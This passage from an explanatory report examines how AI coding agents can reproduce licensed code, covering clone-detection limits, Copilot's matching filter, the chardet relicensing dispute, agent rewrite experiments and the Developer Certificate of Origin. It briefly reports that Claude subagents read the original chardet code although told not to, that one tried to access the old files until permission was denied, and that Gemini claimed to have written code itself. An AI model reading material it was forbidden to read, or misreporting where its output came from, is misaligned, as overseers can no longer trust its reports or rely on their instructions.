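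With a detection rate $t$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $q$ of copied functions, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{tq}{tq + f(1-q)}$$

If one function in 1,000 is a copy and the judge still catches 68% of the copies, it can raise at most about one false alarm per 13,000 functions for 90% of its flags to be right. LiCoEval's strict conditions for a match may come close to that rate, but they miss an unknown number of copies.

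Meeus and colleagues' 68% figure for the judge measures how well it identified functions that behave alike, not how well it detects infringement. Many such functions infringe nothing, and a copy with a bug might not count as a match. The 41% and 6% are therefore best read as a warning about how quickly false alarms accumulate, and the share of flags that would matter to a copyright lawyer could be even lower.

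A project can still use the judge to decide which functions a person should review. Reviewing about 107 flagged functions is much less work than reviewing 10,000, even if only seven turn out to be copies. But the reviewer needs better evidence than the judge's score, such as a shared comment, an odd constant or an identical mistake.

### Searching for an unknown source

Clone detection compares two pieces of code, but a maintainer who receives a function from an agent has only one, and its source could be in any public repository. A detector that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 1,000 false matches when checking a single function against a billion others.

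Search tools avoid most of these comparisons by storing fingerprints in an index. With MinHash, for instance, a tool can split the 128 values into 32 groups of four and compare only functions that agree on every value in at least one group. The chance that two functions pass this test is

$$1 - (1 - J^4)^{32}$$

The search has a nearly 100% chance of finding a copy whose Jaccard similarity to the original is 0.8, but only a 56% chance at 0.4. For the line with the renamed counter, at 0.22, the chance is about 8%. A search can therefore miss a copy whose similarity the same method would have measured correctly if someone had supplied the original.

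Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, gives every file an identifier calculated from its contents. Anyone can calculate the identifier of their own file and check whether the archive holds an identical one. This works well for whole files copied unchanged. If an agent places 40 copied lines in a new file, or changes one character of a copied file, the identifier is different and the lookup finds no match.

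SCANOSS, a scanner for open-source code, uses winnowing to fingerprint parts of files, so it can find a match when only part of a file was copied. It calculates the fingerprints on the user's computer and compares them with a database of open-source files, so a company does not have to upload its source code. It drops spaces and punctuation but keeps names, so heavy renaming can hide a copy. A clean result means only that the scanner found no match in its database.

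A language model can also search the web for pages about a piece of generated code, as in the GitHub Copilot extension described in *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025). The extension extracts the code from those pages, compares it with the generated code and discards weak matches. For the remaining links, it looks for a license in the repository's records, the license file, the website's general policy or the text of the page.

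The researchers tested CodeGenLink on 201 Python and Java tasks. For the 100 tasks based on real projects, the model returned 263 links, and human reviewers judged only 14 highly relevant. For the other 101, which were more common requests, 29 of 278 links were highly relevant. The filter removed most of the rest. When it required clones to cover at least half of the generated code, 88% to 90% of the links it kept were good, and when it required at least 80%, all of them were.

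Those percentages exclude sources the search missed. The researchers could not measure how many it missed, because nobody has a collection of generated code with known origins. So when the tool returns nothing, the code may be original, or its source may be on a page the model didn't find. The tool also found a license for only about 44% of the links. Most of those licenses were correct, but some applied to the web page rather than the code on it.

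### Whether assistants link to the code they resemble

Some assistants provide links with their code, which might show where the code came from. Bifolco and colleagues tested these links in Bing CoPilot, Microsoft's search assistant, and Google's Gemini. They used requests in six programming languages with known online solutions, and excluded generated code so simple that it would match other code by chance. Reviewers then checked whether the linked pages contained code that could plausibly be the source of the assistant's answer.

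Bing CoPilot supplied at least one such link for 48% to 84% of the requests, depending on the language, and Gemini did so for 0% to 14%. Across all languages, the rates were about 66% for Bing CoPilot and 6% for Gemini. Both products have changed since then, so these rates may not describe the current versions.

These assistants attach links after writing the answer, so even a good link shows only that a search found similar code, not where the model got it. Gemini often gave links only after a second request, in which the researchers had to ask where they could find "more information". When they asked for sources instead, Gemini often replied that it had written the code itself.

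The origin was clearer in one case, where a Python answer from Bing CoPilot contained the address of a GeeksforGeeks tutorial and one of its links led to identical code on that site. Like the ticket number in the decompression function, such an address helps identify where the code came from.

### Why a match may name the wrong origin

Bing CoPilot's answer to a request for encryption code in PHP resembled two of the linked sources, a Stack Overflow post and a file in a GitHub project. Either could have been the source, or both could be copies of other code. Their licenses may differ, because code on Stack Overflow comes under a Creative Commons license, while the owners of a GitHub project choose its license. For Go and PHP, at least 40% of the requests produced more than one plausible source.

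A clone scanner can report the wrong license for code that has been widely copied. Suppose 2,000 repositories contain a GPL decompression function, and in many of them the function's header is gone and the whole project carries an MIT license. A scanner that finds one of those copies will report an MIT license. A maintainer who relies on that result may credit the wrong author and believe the problem is solved, although the MIT project never had the right to relicense the function.

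Dates can help identify the original, since the earliest copy in the index is a better candidate than a later one. But the dates may be wrong, because developers can import old code into a new repository without its history, and Git lets them set any date on a commit. The original may also be missing from the index because it was on a website the scanner doesn't cover or in a repository its owner has deleted.

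In other cases there is no meaningful original. GitHub's guide to finding matching code shows a sample log for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. One of the matching files has a GPL license, and for another GitHub found no license. The GPL match might worry a cautious company, but it is no evidence that Copilot copied that file, because this code is even more standard than a textbook quicksort.

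### How GitHub Copilot checks for matches

GitHub has built a search for matching code into Copilot. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced a filter in June 2022 that can block suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring whitespace. But the filter also hid MIT-licensed code and its author's name from developers who would have been happy to give credit. GitHub then began testing code referencing, which shows the suggestion and lists the repositories that contain the code, with their licenses (GitHub, 2023).

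The 150-character threshold excludes many small functions. `unpack` has only 82 characters without whitespace, so an exact copy would be too short on its own. Forty lines of decompression code would normally be long enough. But if the filter ignores only differences in whitespace, as the 2022 description suggests, the two changed variable names could hide the copy, provided they appear often enough to interrupt every stretch of 150 matching characters.

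GitHub's filter runs while a developer types, so it has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files. That is too little time to run code or use an LLM judge, so reworked copies are likely to get through.

GitHub's documentation describes other gaps. The index covers only public repositories on GitHub.com, and GitHub refreshes it just once every few months. For inline suggestions, code referencing checks only what a developer accepts unchanged. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, which is a rate of detected matches and not of copying.

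In February 2026, GitHub added code referencing to its coding agent, but without the option to block matches. Matches appear only in the session logs. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents still described this behavior in July 2026, when GitHub was calling the product Copilot cloud agent. The agent automatically scans its new code for security problems and tries to fix them, but the card mentions no such step for licenses and advises users to do their own "IP scanning".

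Other Copilot agents provide less information. The command-line version can also produce matching code when the setting is Block, and GitHub does not list it among the products that provide references. Spark, which builds whole web applications, can do the same without citing the source. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the cloud agent and Copilot Chat on its website would move to a single policy, so customers should check what Block does after the change.

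### When the indemnity applies

Microsoft and GitHub promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims over Copilot's output. To qualify when using GitHub products, customers must meet the terms in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. They must either set the filter to Block or, if they allow matches with references, comply with the licenses cited in those references. GitHub extended its own protection to the second option for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers. Individual maintainers on other plans may not be covered.

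It is unclear how Microsoft's condition applies to an agent that ignores the Block setting. Read literally, the condition concerns the setting, so a company that chose Block has met it even if the agent produced a match. But if the company had a log linking the agent's code to a GPL file and shipped the code without reading the log, it would be in a weak position. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a filter can flag code after the service delivers it, and the customer then loses protection for that code unless it complies with the cited license. That rule does not apply to GitHub products, but it suggests how Microsoft may view a match found only after delivery.

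Complying with cited licenses is difficult when the matches include an MIT project, a GPL project and a file with no license, and impossible when the agent gives no references, as with Spark. A company that wants to rely on the indemnity for agent-written code should ask GitHub in writing which products the indemnity covers. It should also have someone read the session logs before each merge.

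## Whether a rewrite made with the original at hand is independent

An agent that copies a GPL function leaves matching text that a clone detector can find. But an agent can reimplement an entire GPL project so that almost no text matches, and the new code may still derive from the old.

Suppose the maintainer of the archive library wants the GPL decoder's functionality without the GPL. A developer who writes a decoder from a published format description, without the GPL code at hand, produces an independent implementation. In a clean room, one team studies the GPL decoder and writes a specification, and a second team that has never read the decoder writes new code from the specification. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) cites Compaq's 1982 clone of IBM's BIOS as the most famous example. In source-conditioned rewriting, an agent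 reimplements the decoder with the original in its workspace.

These methods differ in what the writer has read. Any of them could produce the same 40 lines if the format leaves little choice, or code that looks nothing like the GPL version. The March 2026 rewrite of chardet is hard to judge partly because it doesn't fit any of these definitions.

### How Blanchard rewrote chardet

Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla's C++ code and released it under the LGPL in 2006, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library in 2015. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the license if he could, but had no real way to do it (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

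On March 2, 2026, he released version 7.0.0 as an MIT-licensed rewrite with the same package name and interface. Two days later, Pilgrim objected on GitHub that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project because they'd had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He added that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard acknowledged that he had worked on the old code for over a decade and that the rewrite was not a traditional clean room. But he said he had started in an empty repository, with no access to the old source, and had told Claude not to base anything on GPL or LGPL code. He also ran JPlag, which found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between the new and previous versions.

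Blanchard later published a fuller account based on the transcripts of his Claude Code sessions, which showed that Claude had read some of the old code after all. At his request, it had consulted three files of data and training code, which he had written almost entirely himself. On February 27, its subagents also fetched and read all 567 lines of a central file, `universaldetector.py`, though he had not asked them to. He calls this exactly the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid. Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, and the February 27 session was about accepting the old version's parameters. According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files that do the core detection.

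He also checked what Claude had retained from training. Without searching the web, Claude could describe chardet's architecture in detail, though it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and made up names for things that are unnamed in the code.

Nobody appears to have sued. On March 24 Blanchard replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), 0BSD now applies to every 7.x release. He says this avoids the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated code. The change doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if chardet 7 derives from LGPL code, Blanchard can't release it under either license.

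Richard Fontana, a co-author of the GPLv3 and LGPLv3, sees no basis so far for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in it. He took the same view on Fedora's legal mailing list, in a discussion that Beasley (2026) had started, and added that Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while.

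Other Linux projects have been cautious. In July, the Yocto Project, which makes tools for building embedded Linux systems, rejected a proposal by Anavi (2026) to upgrade *python3-chardet* to version 7.4.3. A reviewer cited the project's decision in May to stay on version 6, when it noted that Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7. Bradley Kuhn is leading an analysis of the case at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces the GPL, and advises commercial users to call their lawyers in the meantime. The Conservancy doesn't seem to have published its results yet.

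### The two arguments, premise by premise

Blanchard agrees that he knew the old code well and didn't use a clean room. Pilgrim concludes from this that chardet 7 must be a modified version of the LGPL code, but under American law exposure proves only access. Pilgrim would still have to show that chardet 7 contains protected expression from earlier versions. A clean room makes this harder for a plaintiff to show, but the law doesn't require one. If exposure were enough, volunteering to maintain chardet would have prevented Blanchard from ever writing another encoding detector.

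His exposure to the old code does weaken one of his defenses. If someone found a distinctive piece of it in the new version, he could hardly argue that he had written that piece independently.

Blanchard argues that a clean room is only a means of producing code that isn't derivative, and that he can show directly that his isn't by measuring it. His later JPlag run gave a maximum similarity of 1.30%, from three matches totaling 47 tokens. These were import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of short values that JPlag misidentified. A second tool, Copydetect, found two more substantial overlaps, a way of counting null bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Both seem to follow from the task. Git attributes none of the new version's 3,931 lines to Pilgrim.

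All of this shows that the text is new, but not that the code is independent. As Corbet points out, if a language model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be very low, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original.

Blanchard's table of scores also shows that a low average similarity can be misleading. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 are only 3.3% similar on average because he had added a lot of material for training. But the detection code carried over unchanged, and he agrees that 6.0.0 is still a derivative work. The maximum similarity for that pair is 80%, so he was right to quote the maximum for version 7 rather than the average of 0.04%.

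Blanchard's better evidence of independence is the architecture. The old versions of chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running confidence score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages, which either give an answer or narrow down the candidates. He also compared this design with encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox, and found that they use similar techniques. If other programmers arrived at the same ideas, those ideas are poor evidence of copying from the old versions.

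This is close to the comparison that the *Altai* test requires, but Blanchard has an interest in the outcome, and no independent expert seems to have published such a comparison. He also relies on having written most of the old code that Claude read. Git attributes 510 of the 567 lines in `universaldetector.py` to him, but it attributes each line to whoever last changed it, even if they only reformatted it. Code that he wrote by modifying Pilgrim's could also derive from Pilgrim's.

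### Whether a model trained on the original can be a clean room

A rewrite by a model trained on the original code can't meet the strict definition of a clean room, which requires that the people who write the new code have never seen the original.

In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker argues that every reimplementation of an open-source project has the same problem, because no developer can be completely insulated from public code. She thinks AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who reimplements the program. That works only if the model doesn't contribute remembered code.

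Blanchard argues that training data is less risky than code in the context window, because a model can't reliably reconstruct a particular file from training. Claude's mistakes about chardet support this only weakly, since a model can describe a program badly and still reproduce parts of it when given the right prompt. Starting from an empty repository doesn't guarantee independence either, as Ding and colleagues' experiment showed with overlaps of more than 90%. In chardet's case, the JPlag result is good evidence that Claude did not reproduce long stretches of the old code, even if it remembered the design.

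Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a project can keep the original code out of an agent's workspace but not out of its training data, and that any clean-room claim involving an agent should state this limit. A model trained without the original code would avoid the problem, but its developer would also have to exclude forks and partial copies, many of which carry the wrong license.

The problem may be smaller for closed-source programs, because their source code is less likely to be in the training data. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses ArtCraft, which a developer built with Claude Opus 5.5 as a set of open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications. The project describes them as clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and observation of how Adobe's programs behave. But it's still unclear how much of the code Claude generated and how closely the developer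 directed it.

For an agent to work in something like a clean room, someone has to block its access to the original. The chardet transcripts show that instructions aren't enough. On the first day, a subagent tried to list the files in Blanchard's copy of the old project, and he stopped it by denying permission. Two days later, other subagents read the old code from GitHub, although he had told Claude not to look at it. Someone also has to check the specification, because the agent that writes it could copy comments or other protected text from the original.

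### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original in the workspace

Blanchard and others cite low similarity as evidence of independence, so Moumoula and colleagues tested whether agents could get low similarity scores even with access to the original. If agents can, a low score doesn't show that an agent worked without the original.

The researchers chose six popular Python projects with 911 to 9,951 lines of code each. Five use the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software offered over a network, and one uses the GPL. An operator gave each agent a copy of a project and a fixed prompt to rewrite it, told it to continue if it stopped early, and never edited the code. No prompt asked the agent to evade a license or hide copying.

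The agent then repaired its rewrite using behavioral tests, which ran the original and the rewrite on the same five or six inputs and checked whether the outputs were close enough. The tests exercised only 20% to 58% of the original's code, so a rewrite could pass and still behave differently elsewhere.

Five agents each rewrote the face-swapping program Deep-Live-Cam under three prompts, which gave 15 rewrites. All of them passed the tests after repair. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes and the repair another 15.

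For the other 54 rewrites, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus each rewrote all six projects three times. The prompt asked for a new architecture from the ground up. Forty-six passed the tests, and six of the eight failures were rewrites of ChatTTS, a speech generator. Much stronger models were already available, so these results probably understate what agents can do.

The table shows how similar the 54 ground-up rewrites were to their originals, according to JPlag. A configuration is one agent working on one project.

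| Project | Median similarity | Range | Rewrites below 25% | Configurations with runs on both sides of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | 9.1% | 1.8–29.4% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| algo | 6.8% | 2.2–48.2% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| agenticSeek | 14.0% | 5.7–28.3% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| ChatTTS | 16.5% | 9.1–36.7% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 11.1% | 4.8–19.0% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| heretic | 26.0% | 5.5–80.4% | 4 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
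| All | 12.6% | 1.8–80.4% | 42 of 54 | 7 of 18 |

Of the 42 rewrites that scored below 25%, 34 also passed the behavioral tests. Scores varied widely even when the setup stayed the same. Claude's three rewrites of algo, a tool for setting up a private VPN, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in scores, the project for 14%, and the choice of agent for almost none. The rest came from particular combinations of agent and project.

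In 7 of the 18 configurations, identical runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold, which the researchers chose themselves. At a threshold of 15%, this would have happened in 12 configurations, and at 30% in 5.

### Comparing rewrites with hand-written controls

The researchers also looked for evidence that might survive a rewrite. They listed the outside libraries that each original imports and compiled a "fingerprint" of details such as distinctive strings, numbers, settings and the names of library functions it calls. For a set $A$ of such details, they measured the share that also appears in another program $X$:

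$$\text{Ret}(A, X) = \frac{|A \cap \text{Obs}(X)|}{|A|}$$

Here $\text{Obs}(X)$ is the set of such details in $X$. If an original has 100 details and a rewrite contains 48 of them, its retention is 48%.

On average, the 54 rewrites retained 54% of their original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects shared only 10% and 13%. This difference suggests that a rewrite can be traced to its original, but programs that do the same task may also overlap without copying. Any face-swapping program, for example, needs to recognize faces and process images, and will probably use the same few libraries.

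To see how much of the similarity to the original the task explained, one of the researchers wrote a new version of each project by hand from a description of its capabilities and the behavioral tests. These controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. They matched 49.7% of a larger version of the fingerprint, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites.

Neither measure could distinguish the rewrites from the controls. In a randomly chosen pair of one rewrite and one control, the rewrite would retain more of the fingerprint about 40% of the time and more of the imports about 45% of the time. The margins of error for both figures include 50%, the result expected from guessing. Without the controls, the researchers could easily have mistaken similarities required by the task for evidence of copying.

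The controls are also the weakest part of the study. Each project has only one, and the same person wrote them all after reading the originals, so they wouldn't satisfy the strict definition of a clean room. The author also extended them after seeing the first results, which reversed the result for Deep-Live-Cam. The average rewrite retained more of that project's fingerprint than the control did before the extension, but less than the control did afterward. For algo, the rewrites retained much more than the control, but the control left out part of the program. Six controls are too few to rule out a useful signal.

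The results may not apply to other languages or to larger projects. Five of the six programs rely heavily on machine-learning libraries, and Moumoula and colleagues note that a project built around its own algorithms, such as chardet, might give different results. They also ran no agents from a specification alone, so the study does not show how an agent in a clean room would have scored.

### What a low score is worth

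A high similarity score is good evidence of copying, as long as someone checks that the matches aren't boilerplate. JPlag still worked well when the agents kept the original's file layout, and those rewrites had a median similarity of 64%. The heretic rewrite that scored 80.4% still contained files from the original in its finished version.

A low score doesn't show copying, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. Rewrites of different projects, which had no reason to resemble each other, scored up to 10.5% against one another. Of the 54 ground-up rewrites, 22 scored no higher than that against their own original. Even if every independent implementation also scored that low, by Bayes' rule a score in this range would multiply the odds of independence by at most 54/22, or about 2.5.

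Blanchard's score of 1.29% is below the lowest of the 54 scores, which was 1.8%. But rewrites of different projects had a median similarity of 3% to each other, and at that level a few import statements can determine the result. Moumoula and colleagues think a score like his could come either from independent work or from an agent that had the old code open. They take no position on whether chardet 7 is derivative.

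A published score may also be the lowest of several. In each of the 18 configurations, the lowest of the three runs scored 17.2% or less. A developer could publish that run with its true score, and readers would have no way of knowing about the others. The researchers recommend asking how many versions the developer generated and how the developer chose between them. Nothing suggests that Blanchard picked the lowest of several rewrites, and he has published the transcripts of his sessions.

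After the dispute, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, did not recommend rejecting an AI-generated program over legal risk if it had "verified low-similarity to other works", according to Blanchard. But in the Luxembourg study, most rewrites made directly from copyleft code also had fairly low similarity, which weakens that advice.

### Why the session record matters more

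Moumoula and colleagues give more weight to evidence about the process than to evidence about the output. In their study, the prompts, logs and workspace contents showed that the agents had the original, but the similarity scores and retained details did not.

In the chardet case, the similarity score did not show that subagents had read `universaldetector.py`, and Blanchard's first account didn't mention it. The transcripts showed that they had, but also that Claude read the file after it had written the detection engine, which helps Blanchard's case. Willison had already found a reference to another of the old files in the rewrite plan, which Blanchard had left in the public repository.

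A session record shows what an agent read, but not whether it copied anything or what the model recalled from training. The person claiming independence usually keeps the record and could leave out an inconvenient session, or read the original elsewhere and steer the agent from memory. A court would still have to compare the two programs. The record is most useful for testing a claim that the agent never had access to the original, which a similarity score can't confirm.

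### Whether cheap rewriting ends copyleft

If anyone can turn an LGPL library into an MIT one in five days, other copyleft projects could lose their protection the same way. Critics call this license laundering. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft worked because rewriting a large program took years of skilled labor, so complying with the license was usually cheaper. Agents have already made rewriting cheaper than complying for small libraries, and Hatta expects only the largest systems to remain protected by their complexity. Even when a rewrite is legally a derivative work, most maintainers can't afford to sue a large company over it.

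The Luxembourg study supports the claim about cost, at least for programs of up to 10,000 lines. ArtCraft suggests that agents can now handle much larger programs, though it is only a lightweight alternative to Adobe's software.

Blanchard calls the concern legitimate but says the legal mechanism is old. GNU, the project for which Richard Stallman created the GPL, was a reimplementation of Unix. Now, though, an individual maintainer can do what once took a company with a large budget. He concedes that earlier teams hadn't memorized the source code as Claude may have, but argues that memorization matters only if it produced a derivative work.

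Some people welcome the change. In Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*, Glyn Moody argues that AI makes copyright irrelevant for both open and proprietary software, because users care about what a program does, not how someone wrote it. He thinks this threatens the way open source has developed for 40 years, but also gives volunteers an opportunity, since they could get much more done in a weekend. By November, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* described the end of software copyright as already under way.

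Hatta discusses Stefano Maffulli's argument that AI coding is a "second liberation". The GPL gave everyone the right to modify software, but few people had the skill, and agents give it to the rest. Hatta replies that users who depend on a closed model have only exchanged one vendor's control for another's. Weinberg (2026) thinks open-source developers could learn from open hardware designers, who have long shared their work without comprehensive intellectual property protection.

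Both critics and optimists may be assuming too much about the law. Hatta acknowledges that a rewrite can infringe through its structure alone, and doesn't claim that laundering already succeeds legally. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whom Blanchard cites, thinks relicensing could be legal if the old program's protected architecture doesn't survive in the new one. Moumoula and colleagues took care to release their 69 rewrites under the original licenses.

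Derivative-work law probably covers an agent's rewrite that follows the original module by module, but it doesn't cover one that only does the same job, just as it never covered such rewrites by people. Proof is the harder problem for copyleft authors, who would have to find the rewrite, show what the agent took from their program, and pay for a lawsuit in which a judge might see low similarity scores as convincing evidence that the rewrite is independent.

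Meeker thinks copyleft has been slowly declining for years, but doubts that many companies will rewrite programs just to avoid it. They would have to maintain the new version themselves, which usually costs more than complying with the license, and other people might not trust it.

Blanchard already maintained chardet and kept its name, so the new version reached users through ordinary updates. Keeping the name was a large part of the controversy. In ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric argues that if the code is independent, it should have an independent name. Blanchard considered a new name but wanted everyone to get the faster version automatically. The choice of name is a matter for trademark law and doesn't affect whether the code is derivative.

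Some developers have responded to AI rewriting by adopting copyleft licenses. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs, began moving its code from the MIT license to the GPL in November 2026. *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026) says that companies had published commercial clones without crediting Asahi, and that some had used AI to rewrite its code and hide where it came from. The GPL will require clones that copy the code to share their source, but it covers an AI rewrite only if the rewrite is a derivative work.

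## Whether a sign-off can certify code no human wrote

Projects rarely have a session record or an expert comparison to show where the code in a patch came from, so many rely on the contributor's word. The best-known form of this promise is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit code under the project's license. Its wording dates from 2004 and assumes that a person wrote the code.

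### The certificate and its four clauses

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. A jury later found that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights, but the dispute had shown Linux developers that they lacked a good record of who had supplied which code. In May 2004 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that each contributor add a `Signed-off-by:` line with their name and email address to the commit message. A contributor who adds this line makes the certification in the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Git adds the line when a developer commits with the option `-s`. Other projects have since adopted the DCO, including the compiler collection GCC and the machine emulator QEMU.

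A signer certifies at least one of clauses (a), (b) and (c), and always clause (d):

- **(a)** The contributor created the code "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the license indicated in the file.
- **(b)** The code builds on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source license, and that license lets the contributor submit the result.
- **(c)** Some other person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the code directly to the contributor, who has not modified it.
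- **(d)** The contributor understands that the contribution and the sign-off are public and that the project may keep a record of them indefinitely.

The words "to the best of my knowledge" appear only in clause (b), where they apply to the license of the earlier work. Someone who signs under clause (a) states without that qualification that they have the right to submit the code, so they can certify something false even if they believe it.

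If the 40-line decompression function is a copy, a sign-off gives the project no rights in it, and the DCO doesn't oblige the signer to pay for the consequences. The sign-off does identify someone the project can ask about the code. It may also help show good faith, which matters in American courts because willful infringement can lead to much higher damages.

### Three contributors and the same function

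Suppose one person has an agent write the decompression function and then edits it. Another submits the agent's version without reading it. In a third case, the agent opens the pull request on its own.

| Clause | A person edits the code | A person submits it unread | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Created by me | True of the edits, but the right to the rest is uncertain | Doubtful, because the person wrote only a prompt | No |
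| (b) Based on licensed work | Yes, if the person knows the source and its license fits | No, because the person knows of no source | No |
| (c) Received from a person who certified it | No | No | No |
| (d) Public record | Yes | Yes | No, because a program cannot agree to anything |

Clause (a)'s authorship requirement is lenient toward someone who edits agent-written code, because "in part" sets no minimum. Many developers change much of what an agent writes. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) cites a study of roughly 6,000 real sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the users' commits. But the right to submit has to cover the whole function. If the agent reproduced it from a GPL project, rewriting the main loop gives the editor no right to the remaining lines.

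Clause (b) works well when an agent retrieves code openly. If the session record shows that the agent adapted a decoder from an MIT-licensed project, a contributor who reads the record can keep the notice and sign honestly. The clause works badly for code from the model's weights, because it requires the signer to believe that some earlier work has a suitable license, and that is hard to believe about a work they have never identified. This weakens the argument that someone who has checked nothing can sign because, to the best of their knowledge, there is no problem.

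Clause (c) cannot cover an agent's output, since the agent is not a person and has certified nothing. The clause matters more for the maintainers who pass a patch along, each of whom adds a sign-off in the Linux kernel. A maintainer who relies on clause (c) states that someone earlier in the chain certified the code. That is true even if the original contributor was wrong, so a patch with five sign-offs may rest on one person's guess about what an agent wrote.

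An agent acting alone can still add a `Signed-off-by` line to a commit. If it runs in a developer's terminal and commits with `-s`, Git inserts the developer's name from its settings. The line therefore doesn't prove that the developer read the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) or the code.

### Why QEMU refused to accept such sign-offs

In June 2025, QEMU adopted a policy based on a strict reading of the DCO. The project declines any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", according to QEMU's *docs*.

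QEMU contributors must assert that they have the right to submit their code under the project's license. Models learn from code under many licenses, and Daniel Berrangé, who wrote QEMU's policy, points out that even if all the training material is open source, some of its terms will probably conflict with QEMU's. According to the commit message that introduced the policy, there is no broad consensus on what this means for a model's output, and vendors who promise a free choice of license have a conflict of interest. The project therefore concludes that a contributor cannot credibly claim to comply with clause (b) or (c) for that output.

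Berrangé writes that it is "unclear" how anyone could comply and that QEMU won't accept the legal risk. Contributors may still use AI to research an interface, analyze code or find a bug, as long as they don't submit its output.

QEMU accepted code generators that fill in a boilerplate template, provided that the copyright and licensing of their output are clear. Someone who runs such a tool can inspect the template and knows what they put into it, but nobody can list the sources of a function written by a language model.

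An earlier draft of QEMU's *docs* explicitly stated the underlying premise that, to satisfy the DCO, a contributor must "fully understand the copyright and license status" of the patch. According to the draft's cover letter, also in QEMU's *docs*, Berrangé himself worried that the policy might go too far in interpreting the DCO. The colleague who revived the proposal kept his text largely intact, reasoning that the project could relax a strict policy more easily than tighten a loose one.

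QEMU has since moved some way toward relaxing its restrictions on AI use. In 2025 Paolo Bonzini set out an informal process for exceptions in *docs/code-provenance*. A contributor explains how they want to use AI and tries to agree with the project on why a claim of DCO compliance would be credible in that case. Bonzini wrote that exceptions do not "solve the AI copyright problem". In granting one, the project adopts a position that a reasonable contributor could hold.

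In May 2026, Bonzini proposed going further (*QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*). He argued that a total ban was easy to maintain when model output was rarely usable, but that better tools had made it harder to justify. The proposal would allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, if contributors disclosed it (Linuxiac, *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*). A second version, in QEMU's *docs/devel*, would rename the policy page "Code provenance and AI usage".

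The proposed limits make sense for licensing, since mechanical changes and two-line fixes rarely contain much that copyright protects. The case for tests is weaker, because a long test file can contain plenty of original expression.

### Red Hat's reply

Red Hat's lawyers read the DCO more loosely than Berrangé and Bonzini do, though both men post from Red Hat addresses. In the lawyers' view, the DCO requires a responsible person to reasonably believe that they may submit the code, and it has never required line-by-line proof of origin.

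Red Hat accepts that a model will occasionally reproduce existing code. It advises developers to review AI output as carefully as any other contribution, and to turn on features that flag long matches with open-source code. It argues that these steps, together with disclosure and human oversight, reduce the risk "without treating all AI use as inherently tainted".

Matteo Collina, who used Claude Code to write a 19,000-line contribution to Node.js, makes a similar case. According to a summary on daily.dev, he argues that the DCO has always concerned the contributor's accountability, whatever tools they use. He also says that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. This complicates his argument, because a contributor can accept responsibility for 19,000 lines much faster than they can check them.

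Both sides accept that nobody can list the sources of a model's output, but they disagree about whether a person must know those sources to sign honestly. QEMU's earlier draft required a full understanding of the code's legal status, while Red Hat requires only a reasonable belief.

The text and history of the DCO support Red Hat's position. Clause (b) explicitly allows for the limits of a contributor's knowledge, and human contributors have never been able to trace everything they learned from other people's code. George Harrison would presumably have signed a similar certification for "My Sweet Lord" in good faith, though a court found that he had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine."

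Still, someone who writes a function by hand usually remembers whether they had another project's file open, while someone who submits an agent's function has no such memory. Careful review can't replace that memory. A reviewer who doesn't know the GPL file can understand every line of the decompression function and find all its bugs without recognizing it as a copy.

So the belief must rest on how often agents copy, which depends on the task. If one function in 1,000 reproduces licensed code, a contributor who signs off on a patch of 20 functions will almost always be right. But a project that accepts 1,000 such patches would still have about 20 false certifications, all made in good faith.

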